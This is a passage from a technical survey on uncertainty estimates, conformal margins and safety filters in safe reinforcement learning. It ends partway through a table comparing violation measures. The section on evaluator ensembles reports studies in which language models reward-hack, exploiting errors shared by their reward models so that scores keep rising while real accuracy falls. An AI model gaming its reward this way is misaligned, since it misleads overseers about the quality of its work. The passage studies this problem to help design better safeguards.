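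Suppose a warehouse robot may take a route only if the chance of an accident is at most 0.20. Five neural networks learn to estimate this chance from labels by people who watch footage from a ceiling camera. The footage is too coarse to show the cables lying across one aisle, so when the robot snags a cable and stops, the labellers assume it is waiting and mark the run safe. Another route, past a loading dock, has accurate labels but very few of them.

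| Route | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 1 standard deviation | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable aisle | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Loading dock | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.113 | 0.253 | 0.05 |

The networks all predict the same cost for the cable aisle, so the margin there is zero whatever multiple of the standard deviation the designer chooses. The aisle also passes under the worst-case rule. Both routes pass without a margin, so the robot might take either. Adding a margin of one standard deviation for caution rules out the other route, so the robot takes the cable aisle, which is the dangerous one.

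One network with different information could help, but more labels from the same camera or fifty networks instead of five would not. If one of the five learned from people who had walked the aisle and predicted 0.40, the mean would be 0.088 and the standard deviation 0.156. Their sum, 0.244, would rule the aisle out.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for ensembles of language models that judge the quality of a response. They split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent and each judge's own part has the same variance,

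$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and $D$ is the disagreement, measured as the variance among the judges' scores. The shared part doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. If its variance is 0.04 and the variance of each judge's own part is 0.01, going from five judges to a hundred lowers the variance of the average's error from 0.042 to 0.0401. It can never fall below 0.04.

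A designer cannot detect an error shared by all the models from their scores alone. Five predictions of 0.01 are equally consistent with a true chance of 0.01 and no error, or a true chance of 0.40 and five models that are all too low by 0.39. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs outside evidence about the true cost or an extra assumption about the errors.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a search can exploit these errors. If a program picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, the average score overstates that candidate's quality by at most

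$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

in expectation, apart from any constant offset, where $v$ limits the spread of the average's error. The same argument applies in reverse to a search for low predicted costs. With $v=0.01$, the bound is 0.30 for 100 candidates and 0.43 for 10,000. It grows slowly, but reinforcement learning also uses earlier scores to choose new candidates. The bound then holds only if the errors remain centred on zero and no more spread out, given everything the search has already found.

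### What disagreement can detect

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) showed the problem in practice with ensembles of reward models used to train language models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model to score well. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the reward models had similar errors.

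*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with several evaluators. It trained a language model on grade-school maths problems, using the combined judgements of an ensemble as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising, just as with a single evaluator. The experiment involved rewards, not safety costs, but a policy that minimises a learned cost can exploit errors shared by the evaluators in the same way.

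*UNIQ* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It cites earlier experiments in which ensembles disagreed little on data like their training data and much more on unfamiliar data. It treats scale as the main remaining problem, since a disagreement of 0.1 may be large in one task and small in another. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) relies on the same property to steer robots away from failures absent from the training data of their learned world model.

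These views are compatible. Disagreement can indicate that an input is unfamiliar, but it may miss the error in the cable aisle, where the input is familiar and the labels are wrong. Disagreement also does not prove that an unfamiliar action is dangerous. *BCPPO* (2026), which penalises disagreement among cost critics, notes that this disagreement may reflect limited data or unstable training and that it gives no safety guarantee.

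Lower disagreement within an ensemble is not evidence of coverage either, because similar estimates can all be too low. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that larger ensembles of cost critics gave more stable estimates and safer policies. That stability is useful for training, but a test of coverage has to compare the estimates with the true cost.

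### A margin from held-out errors

Conformal prediction makes that comparison. It sets the margin from the model's measured errors on data that the model didn't learn from, rather than from disagreement. Suppose a designer has 99 held-out cases with known costs and accepts a miss rate of 10%. For each case, the designer subtracts the predicted cost from the true cost, then sorts the 99 differences and takes the 90th smallest as the margin. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. With $n$ errors and a miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin's position in the sorted list is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, which here is $100\times0.9=90$.

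If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 0.15, that is the margin, and a predicted cost of 0.03 becomes 0.18. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. This holds even for a poor model, because larger errors produce a larger margin.

The guarantee formally requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability. It holds on average over possible sets of held-out cases. For one set of 99, the actual miss rate will usually be between about 5% and 17%.

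The 90% coverage is also an average over situations. If one trip in ten is on ice, the margin could cover every dry trip and no icy one and still reach 90%. An agent that prefers icy roads because their predicted cost is low would then exceed its bound on most trips.

Covering a whole run is harder than covering one step. If a 10% chance that the margin fails is divided equally among 100 steps, each step is allowed only 0.1%. Setting a margin at that level requires at least 999 errors measured on held-out data, and the margin is often very wide. Ma and colleagues get narrower margins by giving each held-out run a single score, its largest weighted error. Their margins apply to the robot's movements, and the designer supplies the safety constraint.

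For a learned cost, the held-out cases need to be labeled with true costs. Labels from the same ceiling camera would also omit the cables, so the measured errors in the cable aisle would be close to zero and the conformal margin would be as misleading as the ensemble's.

### When the policy changes

Training with the margin changes the policy, and the new policy produces different data. The old held-out errors may then be a poor guide to the new ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that its margins are valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. The safety filter can also cause a mismatch. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that a filter may make a robot perform recovery actions that don't appear in the calibration data.

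One remedy gives more weight to the held-out cases that the new policy is more likely to produce. But *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that these weights don't explicitly account for the dependence between rounds, which arises because each policy learns from data that earlier policies produced.

Another remedy increases the margin to allow for the policy update. If the current margin is 0.15 and the designer can prove that the update raises any error by at most 0.04, a margin of 0.19 works for the next policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* uses this approach, as does *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), for cases such as pedestrians who react to a self-driving car. The 0.04 is hard to find. For a learned cost, it requires a bound on the model's error in states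 that the new policy reaches, and that bound is much of what the designer wanted to know.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the change in behaviour instead. They use data from a policy already known to be safe to decide how aggressively a new policy may act, and they prove that this keeps the risk within the user's tolerance. Their approach suits a team with a trusted policy and a reliable measurement of harm, because it needs both.

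A method can also adjust its margin, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a run of successes. This controls the average miss rate over a long period, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes from coverage after each policy update. A long-run miss rate of 10% allows 900 successes followed by 100 misses, and those misses could all come just after an update.

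#### Adaptive shielding

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses an adjustable conformal margin for robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between episodes. The robot doesn't observe these properties, so it infers their effect by fitting a weighted sum of learned functions to its recent movements. It then uses this sum to predict where each candidate action will lead.

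A shield checks the candidates before the robot acts. If $\nu$ is a safety measure such as the distance to an obstacle, an action passes when

$$\nu(\text{predicted next state})-2L_\nu\Gamma_t>0$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the conformal margin and $L_\nu$ limits how fast the safety measure changes with the prediction error. With $L_\nu=1$ and a predicted clearance of 0.5, an action passes if the margin is 0.2 and fails if recent errors have widened it to 0.3. If no candidate passes, the robot takes the one with the highest score.

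Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted miss rate and $\bar\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, allows for steps on which the robot doesn't select a safe action. They set $\delta$ to 2%. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 0, the bound is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If it is 0.1, the bound is 11.8%, and at 1 it is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the margin covers the prediction error with probability 98% at each step. An adaptive margin aims for that rate over time but doesn't guarantee it at each step.

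The experiments used eight combinations of robot and task in Safety Gymnasium, with three seeds and a cost limit of zero. In training, the hidden parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. Kwon and colleagues report that the shield, combined with a training penalty on costly actions, consistently had a high return and a low rate of unsafe steps in these tests. Their six comparison algorithms did worse on this trade-off, even though they were given the true hidden parameters. The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and the combined method increased the running time by 5% to 45%.

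These results are encouraging for unfamiliar dynamics, but they don't show that the method can handle an unknown cost, because the shield is already given a way to calculate safety from a predicted state. The main results plot costs and returns but not how often the prediction errors stayed within the margin. Kwon and colleagues list false confidence as a primary risk, particularly if the prediction functions' training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

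### Excluding states where the models disagree

An agent can also use disagreement to decide where its model is reliable enough to use. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) do this with a filter called UPSi in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. They argue that Gronauer and colleagues' planner can exploit its networks' errors where those networks are uncertain, so UPSi forbids plans that enter such regions.

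For a single state variable, UPSi calculates

$$G=\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance}+\text{disagreement variance}}$$

and requires the result to stay above a threshold. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the disagreement variance is 0.01, $G$ is 0.8. If both are 0.04, it is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.7 would rule the action out. Where the model passes, UPSi, like Gronauer and colleagues' planner, checks that the whole region the robot might reach is safe.

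The proof assumes that the average prediction has negligible bias wherever the networks agree closely enough to pass this test. An error shared by the networks violates this assumption because it leaves $G$ high while moving the whole region to the wrong place.

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested coverage directly on a cart-and-pole task by simulating the true system 100,000 times. The predicted regions consistently contained the outcomes, which is good evidence that the calculation works when its conditions hold. They assumed known limits on the noise and on how quickly the dynamics can change, and they tested only the part of the state space where the model was reliable.

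The version they used during training omits several parts of the calculation, so it loses the guarantee. Across eight seeds on a pendulum, a cartpole and a simulated drone, it still had fewer violations than Gronauer and colleagues' planner and earned similar rewards to an agent without a filter. The improvement was larger on the cartpole and the drone than on the pendulum. Excluding uncertain regions seems to reduce model exploitation in practice. The designer supplied the constraints in all these tests, so the results don't show what would happen with a wrong cost model.

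### Safety information from outside the training data

Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, avoid learning the cost from labels. Their method, SAVMPC, assumes that a robot can never recover from an unsafe state, such as a broken axle. Before the robot acts, a planner uses a simulator to look for a path from the next state back to the present one. If the present state is safe and such a path exists, the next state must also be safe, because the robot could not return from an unsafe one.

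SAVMPC aims for no false negatives, meaning it should never call an unsafe state safe. It may reject safe actions, for example when the planner fails to find a route that exists. Pflueger and Everett compared its answers with the truth in 300,000 random runs of up to ten steps, in an area with fifteen obstacles. It disagreed with the truth 264,064 times with a tight tolerance for returning to the earlier state, and 27,974 times with twice that tolerance. In both tests, every disagreement was a safe state that SAVMPC had rejected.

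This is a stronger test than a low collision count because it checks the safety judgements themselves. But the actions were random, not chosen by a policy that could exploit errors in those judgements. The looser tolerance also weakens the proof, because the robot may only return near a safe state. Most importantly, the simulator has to include every relevant hazard. If it omits the cables, the planner may choose a return path through them. The method would also approve a collision that hurts someone, as long as the robot could still return to a safe state.

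#### PROCO

Language models are another source of information when the data contain few or no violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, consider recordings in which an operator always stops the robot before a collision. Every recorded state is safe, but in some the robot is moments from a crash it could no longer avoid. Nothing in the data leads an ordinary learner to treat those states differently.

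The PROCO method gives a language model a description of the task and its safety constraint, and prompts it to write a cost function stricter than the description. The function must flag every sample in a small unsafe set, and neither too many nor too few of the safe samples. If the function fails, PROCO returns the errors to the language model and requests a new version. PROCO then uses an ensemble of dynamics models to simulate what might follow each recorded state and learns which states lead to violations. When the dynamics models predict different next states, PROCO uses the most dangerous one.

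PROCO's main experiments started from data with no violations but kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function, so they don't quite show that PROCO can work when nobody has observed a violation. The check can also miss rare hazards. If one hazard causes 1% of violations, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent unsafe samples will include it.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks with three seeds. They counted a normalized cost of up to 1 as safe, although the formal goal was zero. FISOR, an existing method for learning from recorded data, was safe on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO. Adding PROCO reduced FISOR's average normalized cost from 10.70 to 0.60 and its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Safety got worse when the researchers removed either the instruction to be stricter or the checks on the cost function. It was also worse with DeepSeek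 R1 than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so coverage can depend on which language model writes the function.

They also compared PROCO's safety classifications with those of a reference model, a version of FISOR trained on many more unsafe examples. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when the reference model classified it as unsafe. This is close to a direct test of coverage, although the reference model is itself learned.

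PROCO could help with the missing cables if someone mentioned them in the description and the robot's sensors detected them. The experiments gave the language model the relevant constraint, so they mainly test whether it can turn a known rule into a cautious cost function, not whether it can identify a hazard that nobody mentioned.

### A test that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would train the same agent twice in a simulator with a known true cost, once with labels that include every hazard and once with one hazard removed from all the labels, including the held-out ones. At regular points in training, the researchers would sample states and actions from the current policy and count how often the true cost exceeded the agent's upper bound. They would report this miss rate separately for each hazard and repeat the experiment with ensemble margins, conformal margins and costs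 written by a language model.

If the miss rate stayed near its target in the fully labelled version however long training continued, the uncertainty estimates would be trustworthy on problems with good labels. If the miss rate rose while disagreement between the models stayed low, optimisation would be leading the policy towards errors that the models share. Misses that appeared only when the labels omitted a hazard would suggest a problem with the data, which a better uncertainty formula would not correct.

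Outside a simulator, the team would have to use independent inspections in place of the known cost. About 300 random checks without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that a policy's miss rate is below 1%. The team would need new checks after each substantial policy update. Inspectors also make mistakes, and Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a single reference look exactly like an error shared by all the models. They recommend using two references whose errors are independent. In the warehouse, these could be a person walking the aisle and a sensor on the robot's wheels.

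## What caution costs in reward and exploration

A designer can guarantee that an action's true chance of causing an accident never exceeds its estimated upper bound by setting every bound to 1, but a warehouse robot that follows these bounds will never leave its charging station. Critics of pessimistic methods argue that a milder version of this problem is common, and that many cautious agents are too restricted to work or learn well.

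### How pessimism holds an agent back

The simplest way caution reduces reward is by ruling out good actions. RLSF's overestimates, for example, pushed its return on the Button task below zero. Small errors add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly rejects 5% of safe actions and its errors are independent, a safe 20-step route stays fully open only 36% of the time. The best policy may therefore be unavailable at first, even if it is safe. Wendl and colleagues point out that if an agent searches only among policies that count as safe under the worst-case model, it may never find the best one.

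A safety critic that overestimates cost can also stop guiding the policy away from danger. Training shifts each action towards higher reward and lower predicted cost, so it relies on differences between the cost estimates. If steering left has a cost of 0.2 and steering right has a cost of 0.6, adding 0.3 to both leaves the difference unchanged. But if estimates are capped at 1, adding 0.9 makes both equal to 1 and the difference disappears. The update then depends on reward alone and may move the policy towards the hazard. Bethell and colleagues argue that overestimates also do harm where the agent is already safe, because misleading cost gradients there can outweigh the reward.

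Caution can also prevent an agent from collecting the data that would show the caution is unnecessary. In the warehouse example, a margin of one standard deviation ruled out the loading dock, although the dock was safe enough to use. Fourteen trips without an accident would show with 95% confidence that the chance of an accident is below the limit of 0.20, but the robot isn't allowed to make even one. If using the dock would yield 4 more reward per trip than the usual route, the robot forgoes that reward on every trip for as long as it operates. Penalties for actual violations can have a similar effect. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, heavy penalties early in training can deter an agent from exploring risky regions with high rewards and leave it stuck with a mediocre policy.

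### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues designed the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) to keep the pessimism of CSC but concentrate it on actions that are both uncertain and costly. USC measures uncertainty by how strongly a state and action could influence the critic's parameters:

$$u(s,a)=g^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,g_i^\top+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's estimate for that state and action with respect to the critic's parameters. The $g_i$ are the corresponding gradients for the $B$ examples in the current training batch, and $\delta I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. If the critic were a table, the score would be about $1/n$ for a state-action pair that appears $n$ times in the batch. Unlike CSC's shift, the score depends on how much data there is.

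It has two weaknesses as a measure of what the agent knows. The sum covers only the current batch, so a situation the agent has met thousands of times can look unfamiliar if the batch contains few similar examples. The formula also doesn't use the observed costs, so, like ensemble disagreement, it would miss the mislabelled cable aisle.

USC turns the score into a weight, $\tilde u=\log(1+u)$, and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. In the table example, the weight is 0.69 for the pair that appears once and 0.05 for the pair that appears twenty times, so the rare pair gets about 14 times as much pessimism. The critic's loss is

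$$\tfrac12\big(Q_c(s,a)-y\big)^2+\tfrac12\,\tilde u(s,a)\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{z(s,a')}-z(s,a)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the Bellman target, the $a'$ are random actions, and $z$ is the critic's estimate after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Bethell and colleagues intend the second term to raise the estimates for alternative actions. But minimising the formula as printed lowers the estimates for the random actions and raises the estimate for the recorded one, the reverse of what CSC does. The sign may be a misprint, and anyone reimplementing USC should check it against the published code.

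The weighting doesn't reduce uncertainty. Bethell and colleagues note that poorly represented regions could stay "permanently over-penalised", so USC adds a refinement step. After each update, it picks the most uncertain examples in the batch and finds similar recorded examples for which the critic's uncertainty is low. It then moves each uncertain estimate towards a weighted average of these neighbours' costs, with closer neighbours counting more. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 0.2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the target is 0.05. A penalty keeps the estimate from changing too much at once.

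This can reopen a region without the agent visiting it, but it adds no new information about it. Averaging two safe patches of floor will make a narrow hole between them look safe too. The formula also seems to average the costs of single steps, although the critic predicts total future cost. If the code does the same, refinement would make a car that is about to crash look safe, because its current step has zero cost.

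#### A retest of CSC

Bethell and colleagues compared USC with an unconstrained agent, a plain safety critic and CSC, all built on the DDPG learning algorithm, with five runs each. In the car tasks, a simulated car drives to a goal or a button among hazards, and each contact has a cost of 0.2. FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah has a speed limit. Each cell gives the average cost per training episode, followed by the reward.

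| Task and cost limit | Unconstrained | Plain critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1 | 1.05 / 6.57 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| CarGoal2, 5 | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.01 / 6.38 |
| CarButton2, 5 | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
| FetchReach, 5 | 8.19 / −4.36 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
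| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 21.82 / 5.71 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

The paper's main claim is that USC reduces violations by about 40%, but on CarButton1 that reduction is relative to the unconstrained agent. USC's cost there was 6.01, which is 20% over the limit and slightly higher than the costs of the plain critic and CSC. USC earned the most reward on CarButton1, and on CarButton2 it earned more than CSC at about the same cost.

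On CarGoal2, USC had the lowest cost of the four, though it was still just over the limit. Its cost was only 0.23 lower than CSC's, while the reported spreads are 1.27 and 1.44. The full paper also includes Stooke's Lagrangian rule, which had a cost of 4.94, just under the limit, but a reward of only 5.88.

CSC exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. On HalfCheetah its cost was 27 times the limit, yet it earned less than the unconstrained agent. The critic's estimates may have been high without indicating how to lower the cost. Excessive caution alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The retest also differs from the experiments of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm and trained CSC on a failure signal instead of graded costs.

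Bethell and colleagues tested the gradient explanation by comparing the slopes of each critic's cost map on CarGoal2 with the true slopes. The mean squared error was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for the plain critic and 1.95 for CSC. This is good evidence that USC's map is more accurate, but weaker evidence that gradients explain the lost reward. CSC earned 8.65 on this task, almost as much as USC, while the plain critic earned only 7.54 despite having a smaller error than CSC. CSC's map also came closest to the true contrast between hazardous and safe areas, so it cannot have been completely flat.

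Bethell and colleagues meant the refinement step to relieve excessive caution, but compared with runs without it, refinement mainly lowered the cost on CarButton2, from 8.02 to 6.32, with little change in reward. On HalfCheetah, it lowered the cost from 0.62 to 0.20 but also cut the reward from 6.64 to 3.76. USC took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

Ten test runs per task after training give the clearest sign of agents doing too little. USC completed every run on both Button tasks. CSC completed 70% on CarButton1 and 80% on CarButton2, while the plain critic completed 50% and 0%. The agent trained with Stooke's rule had a cost of zero on both tasks but never pressed the right button. That rule doesn't use an inflated critic, so an agent can learn to avoid harm by achieving nothing even without pessimism.

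USC's higher success rate came with more contacts on CarButton1, where its test cost was 15.9 compared with 7.9 for CSC. On CarGoal2 its test cost was 20.3, and whether that exceeds the limit depends on how contacts were counted. If each contact counted as 0.2, USC's cost was four times the limit. But the test costs on the car tasks are all exact multiples of 0.1, as they would be if each of the ten runs had counted every contact as 1. In that case, 20.3 is about 4.1 in the limit's units, and USC stayed within it.

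### Falling back on a conservative policy

Refinement revises estimates using data the agent already has. SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, has the agent collect new data, with a conservative prior policy ready to take over. This prior policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. It may perform poorly, but it must be safe under every dynamics model the designer initially considers plausible.

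Before each step, SOOPER asks what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the prior policy for the rest of the run. It allows the action if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\gamma^t\,\hat Q_c^{\text{prior}}(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d$$

where $\hat Q_c^{\text{prior}}$ is the predicted future cost under the prior policy plus a margin for uncertainty about the dynamics. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 12. If the predicted future cost is 8 and the margin is 3, the total is 23 and the agent goes ahead. If the margin is 6, the total is 26 and the prior policy acts instead. SOOPER therefore doesn't have to prove that the new policy is safe for the rest of the run, only that the prior policy could still take over after the next action. This lets the agent visit places that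 the prior policy would avoid.

The agent trains in a learned model of its environment, where a simulated run ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior policy. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from that point, so an agent that can safely do better has a reason to avoid triggering the switch. Training in the model needs no Lagrange multiplier, because the switching rule handles safety in the real environment.

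SOOPER also adds a bonus to the simulated reward when the agent visits states where the model is uncertain, which serves the same purpose as SBSRL's exploration constraint. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues have the agent head for informative states even if uncertainty keeps it from reaching them, so it continues to learn.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit. They also bound the total reward lost over $N$ episodes by

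$$O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from the data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly, the average loss per episode tends to zero, so the agent eventually recovers nearly all the reward that caution costs it at first. If $\Gamma$ grows as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound no longer shows this. ActSafe's guarantee covers only the reward of the final policy, so its agent could perform arbitrarily badly while exploring.

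The proof relies on a strong assumption, that from every state the prior policy's true expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit. A team may know that a controller is safe from its usual starting position without knowing how well it recovers after a less cautious policy has moved the robot somewhere new.

The margin in the theorem is also very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, an uncertainty of just 0.01 adds about 30 to the cost of every step. The prior policy would choose almost every action until the model became extremely accurate.

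In the experiments, SOOPER left the agent much more freedom. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued training with the right ones. On all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and performed at least as well as any other method that did. The same was true on a task with camera images, and SOOPER outperformed the other methods when its prior policy was learned from two million recorded steps. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five runs and met the constraint throughout.

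These results are the best evidence here that caution needn't stop learning, but the simulated ones use costs averaged over 128 runs, not counts of individual failures.

### A filter that loosens as its model improves

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method for safe training that needs no prior policy. The designer supplies a definition of failure and some initial data. An ensemble of seven networks learns the dynamics, and a filter then learns, entirely in simulated runs, to keep the agent away from failures and from states where the networks' predictions disagree. Leaving the region where the model is reliable counts as a failure even if nothing bad happens.

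The filter draws a boundary through the possible actions and allows only those on one side. For a cart that can apply a force between −1 and 1, the filter chooses a number $u$. The size of $u$ is the share of that range to forbid, and its sign gives the direction that stays allowed. If $u=0.25$, the cart may apply any force from −0.5 to 1. If $u=0.9$, it may apply only forces from 0.8 to 1. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one.

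During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays safe and within the reliable region, and −100 for leaving. A small penalty on the size of $u$ discourages it from forbidding more than necessary. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures on the cart task, but the agent earned less reward.

Once the filter works in simulation, the agent trains in the real environment under the filter's control. The new data make the dynamics model reliable over a larger area, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Dyna-SAuR then retrains the filter and the policy from scratch. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes another adaptive filter, which uses its own observed errors to adjust its rule for switching to a safe policy.

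Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In CartPole, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal close to the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed, and its reward rose as the reliable region expanded towards the goal. In Walker, a two-legged robot had to move forward without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR's reward was about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method tested.

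These counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. They collected 30,000 steps for CartPole and four million for Walker. At 500 steps per episode, four million steps is at least 8,000 episodes, and 100 times what Dyna-SAuR collects in one round of safe training. The comparison is fair in this respect, since the other methods had the same number of steps before the count began. But a team with a real robot would have to count failures from the start, unless it already had suitable recordings.

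Dyna-SAuR still earned less reward than a similar method with no safety mechanism on both tasks. Eisele and colleagues also checked the dynamics model on a grid of CartPole states over five rounds of one training run. Every prediction in the region that Dyna-SAuR treated as reliable had an error below 0.01, but the model was accurate over a considerably larger area, so the filter was excluding states that the model could already predict.

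On Walker, the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the reliable region expands too slowly when there are many state variables, 17 in this case. The filter also has to predict outcomes across large parts of a six-dimensional action space, which is why the robot needs so much initial data. SOOPER gives its agent a bonus for exploring uncertain regions, whereas Dyna-SAuR's filter keeps the agent away from them and relies on data near the edge of the reliable region to expand it. Eisele and colleagues propose deliberate exploration as a next step.

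### When lost reward is the lesser harm

Defenders of pessimism reply that an agent can make up lost reward later, but some failures are irreversible. Less caution is also dangerous because learned filters can overconfidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* warns.

The reply is strongest when a failure would kill someone or destroy the only robot, and it has little force in a simulator.

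Caution helps only if doing less is safe. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends that an uncertain system choose an option it can be confident is permissible, which may be inaction "in cases where this is safe", or ask a person for help. A warehouse robot can wait for an answer, but a robot delivering medicine may arrive too late if it waits, and the lost reward is then an irreversible harm.

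The agent must also be able to learn enough to become less cautious. Under its assumptions, SOOPER's bound on lost reward describes a temporary loss, and Dyna-SAuR's improvement on CartPole is an example of a temporary loss. The closed loading dock causes a permanent loss, which grows the longer the robot runs. A team can reopen the dock by having someone supervise those fourteen trips, provided the supervisor can stop the robot before an accident.

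## What reported violation rates measure

Caution is worth the lost reward only if it prevents enough harm. Nearly all the evidence about how much harm it prevents comes from violation rates in simulated robot tasks, and papers count violations in several ways.

### The tasks and their cost limits

Most of these tasks are based on Safety Gym, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists among the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Safety Gym has three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots and tasks, including circling inside a boundary and running under a speed limit. An agent incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard, touches a pillar, or touches or moves a fragile vase.

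Ji and colleagues use a cost limit of 25 per episode for every task. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, this allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. Many later papers use the same limit, but limits vary widely. *SGPC* (2026) also tests limits of 15 and 5. For versions of the Goal task, the RLSF experiments use a limit of 40, the PbCRL experiments use 20, and Bethell and colleagues use 1. Whether a policy with an average cost of 22 counts as safe therefore depends on the paper.

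Some papers choose the limit partly for its effect on learning. On several tasks, the agents in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* rarely failed with a limit of 0 but learned nothing about the task, so the experiments used 0.1.

The unit of cost also varies. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modelled on Safety-Gymnasium. One of its tasks adds a fixed cost whenever a restricted foot touches the floor. In another, a humanoid must stay under a low ceiling, and the cost grows with how far it rises above the permitted height. Both tasks use a limit of 25, so that number may cover many slight violations or a few serious ones. They also made the navigation tasks harder than those in Safety-Gymnasium, and warn that scores on tasks with the same name aren't comparable between the two benchmarks.

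### Measures that pick different winners

"Violation rate" can mean the share of steps that are unsafe or the share of episodes that fail. Some papers instead report the mean cost per episode or the total number of failures during training. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and three trained agents behave as follows.

| Agent | Typical behaviour | Unsafe steps | Mean episode cost | Episodes with an unsafe step |
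|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode | 1.9% | 19 | 100% |
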